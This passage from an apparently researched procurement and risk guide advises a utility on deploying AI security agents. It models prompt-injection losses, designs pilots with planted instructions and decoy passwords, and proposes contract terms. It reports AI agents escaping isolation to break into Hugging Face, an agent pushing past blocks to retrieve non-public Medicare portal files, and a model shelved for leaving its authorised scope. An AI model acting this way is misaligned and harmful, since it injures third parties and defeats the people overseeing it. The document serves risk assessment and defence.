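| Propose billing patches for approval | 0.042 | $300,000, to repair billing errors | $12,600 | $126,000 |
| Change live network settings alone | 0.42 | $1 million | $420,000 | $4.2 million |

The $1 million in the last row assumes that one successful injection in 20 causes a blackout costing $20 million and that the others cost little.

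OpenAI's published result is good enough to support deploying the agent that only reads copies, because the expected loss stays well within the distributor's tolerance even if the true rate is ten times higher than reported. It also supports letting an agent propose patches, though with less room for error. It does not support unsupervised changes, because even if OpenAI's figure is right, the expected loss is nearly three times what the distributor can accept, and the chance of a blackout is about 2% a year, four times the limit.

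The blackout risk would be within the limit only if the failure rate were no more than 0.05%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 6,000 realistic hostile inputs, none of which succeeded. It would be easier to stop the agent from changing relay settings.

### Are the numbers false precision?

The natural objection is that a figure such as 0.042 looks scientific but rests on guesses. Nobody at the distributor knows whether 200 hostile inputs will arrive. A vendor could choose more favorable assumptions to produce a reassuring number, and a tired committee might accept it because it looks precise.

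The objection to the decimals is fair, so the distributor should report ranges or round heavily. But calling the risk "medium" relies on the same guesses without showing them. With the formula, the distributor can change one assumption at a time and see which one affects the decision most.

In the example, proposed patches remain acceptable if the number of hostile inputs rises to 1,000 (an expected loss of $63,000), if engineers catch only 70% of harmful changes ($37,800), or if the failure rate is ten times higher ($126,000). They stop being acceptable if the failure rate is ten times higher and engineers also catch only 70%, which brings the expected loss to $378,000. The distributor therefore needs better evidence on the failure rate and on the share of harmful changes engineers catch, and it can measure both in a pilot. Unsupervised changes stay outside the tolerance even with half as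 many hostile inputs, so the distributor doesn't need to settle whether the true number is 100 or 200.

The method is weakest for rare disasters that nobody has seen, where estimates may range from negligible to ruinous. NIST advises organisations to properly document risks they can't measure. The distributor should then limit the potential damage directly, and not treat a missing number as zero.

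### The cost of not deploying

Refusing the agent also has a downside. In May the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that attackers were building AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop tools. After the Hugging Face attack, the agency (2026) called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting it, starting with lower-risk uses. Yet the agency also helped write the May guidance, under which organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

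The distributor can weigh the two by comparing the benefit and the risk at each level of permission.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious flaw in the billing system now stays open for 60 days, and that the distributor expects to lose $200,000 a year to break-ins through such flaws. With an agent that drafts patches and an engineer who approves them within a day, the time falls to ten days. If the loss is proportional to the time a flaw stays open, the expected loss falls to about $33,000 a year, a saving of $167,000. The expected loss from prompt injection is $12,600 at the published rate and $126,000 at ten times that rate. Both are less than the saving, so the agent is worth having if this scenario is considered alone. A full comparison would also have to include the other four scenarios and the price of the product.

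Removing the engineer's approval would shorten the wait to nine days and save about another $3,300, but it would add more than $400,000 in expected losses if the agent had authority over live settings. Even if approval took a month, letting the agent act alone would save only about $100,000 a year. If a vendor argues that waiting is too expensive for the distributor, that is probably a good reason to have the agent but not to remove the approval.

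If more capable attackers doubled the number of break-ins, the saving from faster patches would double too. But the agent would probably also receive more hostile inputs, and some would come from people using models as good as the distributor's. A growing threat is therefore a stronger argument for finding and fixing flaws quickly than for giving the agent more authority.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including getting rid of low-value processes. If most of the billing system's flaws are in a reporting module that three people use, switching off that module might remove more risk than any scanner would.

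### Designing a pilot

A pilot lets the distributor replace figures from other sources with its own. Before the agent runs, the distributor should write down the number of trials, the results that would stop the pilot and the results that would justify wider permissions.

| Stage | Permissions | Trials | Stop at once if | Widen permissions if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Read copies, with outgoing traffic blocked | 300 different planted instructions, plus a decoy password | The agent reaches anything outside the test network | It obeys no more than two instructions and leaves the decoy alone |
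| Supervised work | Propose patches for real systems | 12 weeks, with 50 deliberately harmful changes in the approval queue | A harmful change goes live, or staff can't halt the agent within five minutes | Engineers catch at least 45 of the 50, and the new estimate is within tolerance |
| Limited autonomy | Perform a short list of reversible actions, such as closing duplicate alerts | 1,000 actions, all of which staff check afterwards | The agent acts outside the list, or a reversal fails | Staff find no serious error; then add one reversible action at a time |

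With a limit of two obeyed instructions in 300, an agent whose true failure rate is OpenAI's 0.21% has about a 97% chance of passing. An agent with ten times that rate has about a 5% chance. The test therefore separates the two cases in the worked example fairly well, and a small utility might be able to run it with help from a specialist or a neighbouring company.

The 300 instructions must differ in wording, hiding place and purpose, because 300 copies of one message would be much closer to a single trial. The vendor should not see them beforehand. If the agent fails, the integrator can change the product and try again with new instructions, but the distributor should keep the failed result in the record, since a product that passes on its fourth attempt may have passed by chance.

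The planted changes in the supervised stage test the engineers, and a second engineer has to remove any that the first approves before they reach a live system. Catching 45 of 50 gives a catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. At OpenAI's published rate, the expected number of successful injections would then be about 0.02 to 0.09 a year. Engineers will probably look harder than usual if they know a test is under way, so the planted changes should be spread over the 12 weeks.

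Some stopping rules can work without waiting for a person. The May guidance recommends protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, since agents can work faster than people can monitor them. It also recommends denying agents write access to logs, so that a compromised agent can't remove evidence. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that a NIST draft similarly suggests defining the conditions for disabling AI autonomy while an organisation responds to a risk. NIST has since renamed that work the Cyber SI Profile and is reviewing comments.

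Even if the agent passed the last stage, the distributor would need a new list of losses, a new estimate and a test on equipment that supplies no customers before letting it change relay settings.

### Who accepts what remains

A named person has to accept the residual risk. It should be the executive responsible for the service that would fail, such as the head of network operations, not the security manager who chose the product. The head of operations would have to explain a blackout if the tool failed, while the security manager gets most of the benefit when it works.

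According to Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, an organisation can respond to a high-priority risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. In the example, the distributor avoids the risk of unsupervised relay changes, mitigates the risk of bad patches and accepts the risk of a spoiled review. It might transfer part of the cost of a billing failure to an insurer or to the integrator. Insurance would cover some of the costs of a blackout, but it wouldn't restore power to the affected households, which never agreed to the risk.

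The record can be short, but it should list the permissions granted, the estimate for each scenario, the most important assumptions and the risks that nobody could measure. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* includes NIST's suggestion to note which residual risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. The executive should also sign an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen the decision, such as a change of model. If no executive will sign for the agent with the permissions the vendor proposes, the distributor should offer narrower ones and run the estimate again.

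## Keeping the evidence current after purchase

The executive's approval needs an expiry date because it covers a product that other companies keep changing. After the distributor signs, the developer may replace the model, adjust its safeguards or correct the system card. An incident elsewhere may also reveal behaviour that did not appear in any test.

### How quickly an approval ages

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August 2026 and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, 87 days later. The supervised stage of the distributor's pilot takes 84 days, so a buyer that began it on the first model's launch day would have finished three days before the higher-rated successor launched. Within the year, Google and Anthropic also replaced models that defenders use. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber followed 3.5, and Claude Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5.

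Developers sometimes keep an old model available after releasing a new one. For example, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to more customers on the day it released GPT-6 Cyber. But when a developer retires a version, its customers have to move to a model they may not have tested.

Ratings changed quickly too. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. An annual approval signed in January would still have been in force after both changes.

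Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same, because some of them run outside the model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to keep adjusting them. A refusal rate the distributor measured in the first month may therefore overstate the actual rate by the sixth. Fewer refusals would make the tool more useful, but it might also carry out more of the actions in a planted instruction.

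### Hugging Face: a victim that found out first

During internal hacking tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on part of Hugging Face's production system, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible at the time. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face on 20 July.

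By OpenAI's account, it told the victim on the day it made the connection. A clause requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would not have helped, because OpenAI's notice would have complied even though it came a week after the intrusion ended.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp how significant the agents' behavior was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed testing two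 days later.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents worked together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the earlier warnings and the discovery on 19 July, so the public account of when OpenAI could have known comes mainly from OpenAI.

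The incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI's products than the headlines suggested, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards and the model behind most of the activity was never meant for release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, also took part. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the attack. A buyer of a product built on Sol had good reason to reopen its assessment in July, but not to assume that its own agent would behave the same way.

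### Medicare: 83 days to an email

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data.

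Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

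| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| From start of intrusion to notice | 9 days | 83 days |
| From identification to notice | Same day | At least 29 days |

OpenAI would have missed the deadline in a 72-hour clause by at least 26 days. But a purchase contract with that clause would not have covered either victim, because neither had bought the agent that attacked it.

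In Australia, AI developers still decide whether to report an incident. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. The recommendation his government accepted is weaker, since it is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". A customer that wants its vendor to notify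 it directly will probably still need a contract that requires this.

### Terms to ask for, and what to do when notice arrives

The 30 days in the table match the federal clause for GSA purchases. The other periods are suggestions.

| Term | What to ask for | What the distributor does on receiving notice |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | A fixed model version where the developer offers one, with no automatic move to a successor | Tests the successor before the old version ends, or cuts the agent back to reading copies |
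| Material changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, new tools or weaker safeguards | Checks the change against its saved configuration and repeats the affected tests |
| Incident notice | A first notice within 24 hours by phone, then daily updates | Revokes the agent's credentials, then works out what it could have reached |
| Definition of incident | Serious action outside the agreed scope, with or without an attacker | Treats the event as an incident until the logs show otherwise |
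| Logs | A full record for at least a year, which the agent can't alter | Copies the relevant logs to its own storage at once |
| Audit and retest | The right to test again after any change and to see the findings of an incident investigation | Repeats its hidden tests and gets the cause and the fix in writing |
| Liability | A separate, higher limit for unauthorised actions | Tells its insurer and starts recording costs |
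| Suspension | The right to stop the agent at any time without penalty, and a refund if the vendor stops it | Switches to the manual procedure that staff have practised |
| Exit | Data export in an open format, help with moving, and proof of deletion | Exports its data, then closes every account the agent used |

The definition of an incident deserves the most care. Suppose the distributor's agent finds the password that the billing server shares with the control room and uses it to log in. No outsider is involved, the password is valid and no data leaves the network. A clause about unauthorised access by third parties might not apply, and the vendor could call the event a product defect or a known limitation of language models. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies this ambiguity in *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) and suggests that the parties consider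 whether "cybersecurity incident" includes prompt injection, privilege escalation and behavioural misalignment.

A workable definition might be any action by the agent that nobody at the distributor authorised and that touched a system, account or data outside the written scope, whether or not an outsider caused it. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report now lists unintended actions by AI agents among new threats.

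Vendors may object that such a definition would generate too many notices, so it needs a minimum severity. At the rates from OpenAI's simulation of coding work, 5,000 tasks a year would produce about three notices of serious behaviour by Astra and about 680 of minor behaviour. The distributor could ask for immediate notice of the serious cases and a monthly count of the rest.

The contract should also define when the 24-hour notice period starts. OpenAI could date its discovery of the Medicare breach from when a reviewer flagged the run, or from when its security team confirmed what had happened. The distributor should ask for the earlier point and accept a first notice that admits uncertainty. Even then, a lot can happen in 24 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, so the notice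 mainly serves to limit further harm.

Notice is of little use if nobody reads it, so the contract should name a phone number that someone answers at night. The distributor should test that number twice a year. The message should also state plainly that an agent entered the distributor's systems. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability", and staff spent several days confirming it.

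The Medicare dates are also the reason to keep logs for a year. When OpenAI's email arrived, an organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had one week left to retrieve the records of 19 June, and one that deleted them after 30 days would already have lost them. For federal purchases, the GSA clause requires contractors to preserve incident evidence for 90 days, according to The Legal 500, but they can't preserve logs that were deleted before the incident was discovered.

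Liability terms can offer less protection than they appear to. If the product costs $120,000 a year and the vendor limits its liability to one year's fees, the distributor would bear more than 99% of the loss from the $20 million blackout in the earlier example. A higher limit for unauthorised actions is worth asking for, but probably not in exchange for weaker incident notice, because the distributor would rather cut off a misbehaving agent than sue over it.

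The buyer can also draw on the GSA clause for its exit terms. The clause requires open export formats and the deletion of fine-tuned models, search indexes, caches and backups as well as the original files. Deleting this derived material matters to a utility because an index of its code and support tickets may reveal its weaknesses almost as well as the originals.

### When supply stops

A government order can also interrupt service, and a notice clause in the vendor's contract would not bind the government. Soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The suspension has ended, and Fable 5.1 is now on general release.

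According to Tillipman, a contract dispute with Anthropic led the US government to designate the company a supply-chain risk and order federal agencies to stop using its technology. By 23 June a court had temporarily blocked both measures, but litigation continued. The block could end, so a buyer should check the current position before signing for a product built on Claude.

This could affect even a utility without federal contracts. Its integrator may also sell to federal agencies, and if the integrator has to remove one developer's model for those customers, it might find it easier to remove the model for everyone. The utility would then receive a replacement model because of a dispute it had no part in.

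A developer can also withdraw a model before launch. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December, AISI had published results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, but a buyer that had paid for features promised on 6.1 would have had to wait, then assess a different model. Payment should depend on what the integrator can deliver and the distributor can test.

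How much to spend on a fallback depends on what the agent does. In the last section's invented example, an agent that drafts patches saved $167,000 a year, or about $460 a day. Losing it for 19 days would cost around $8,700, which wouldn't justify paying for a second product. An agent that staff rely on during an attack may justify one, because a single day without it could be very expensive. If the integrator offers a second model as the fallback, the distributor has to test that model before an emergency.

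### Events that reopen the decision

| Event | What to check first | Permissions in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model, including a new fallback | Repeat the isolated test, with old and new planted instructions | Read copies only |
| New capability rating | Whether isolation and credentials suit a more dangerous model | No new permissions |
| Revised system card | Whether any figure in the risk estimate has changed | Unchanged unless the estimate leaves the tolerance |
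| Adverse outside finding | Whether the finding applies to this configuration | Block the kind of action in question |
| Incident involving the same model | Which safeguards were on, and whether the product has them | Human approval for every change |
| Wider permissions | A new list of losses, a new estimate and the next pilot stage | Old permissions only |

A full reassessment after each event would overwhelm a small team. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September alone. Most events need an hour's work by someone who knows which figures the decision depends on. For example, AISI's higher figure for Astra's supply-chain attacks would be a reason to close an agent's open internet connection that day, but it would change little for an agent that reads copies of code with outgoing traffic blocked.

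When the model changes, the distributor should check the new version against the limit it set for the pilot, no more than two obeyed instructions in 300, as well as comparing it with the old version. Suppose the old version obeyed none and the new one obeys three. If the two were equally good, all three failures would fall on the new version by chance about one time in eight, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the new version is worse. But three failures exceed the limit, so the integrator has to fix the new version or the agent keeps its narrower permissions.

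The expiry date covers events that nobody reports. A year may be reasonable for an agent that only reads copies, six months for one that proposes changes, and three months for one that acts unsupervised. These periods are judgements, but the Medicare delay suggests that they shouldn't be much longer.

### Where the contract runs out

Many buyers won't get these terms, because the largest developers rarely negotiate. Mayer Brown notes that New York's financial regulator expects the firms it supervises to address AI in vendor contracts and specify audit rights, so a bank it supervises can cite that expectation when negotiating. The distributor can instead choose a shorter contract, which gives the vendor more reason to answer questions because it must win a renewal every few months. The distributor can also set its own expiry date, keep its own logs and revoke the agent's credentials without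 anyone's consent.

An integrator may agree to everything and still be unable to deliver it, because it relies on the developer for news about the model. The developer's terms may also forbid the integrator to share that news. The distributor should ask for written confirmation that the integrator may forward the developer's notices. If the developer forbids this, the integrator could at least promise to suspend the agent when it receives a notice, without explaining why.

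Notice deadlines also add up along the supply chain. If the developer, the cloud host and the integrator each have 72 hours, the distributor could hear about a problem nine days after its discovery without anyone being late. One overall deadline, or a duty on each company to forward notices within a few hours, would avoid this.

Whatever the contract requires, a vendor can't notify a customer of something it hasn't detected or has misunderstood. The Medicare breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI's staff saw the alert of 27 June but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The distributor therefore needs to be able to detect misbehaviour itself, as Hugging Face did and Services Australia did not. One inexpensive measure is to leave the decoy password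 from the pilot in the live network, with an alert that phones the on-call engineer if any person or agent tries to use it.
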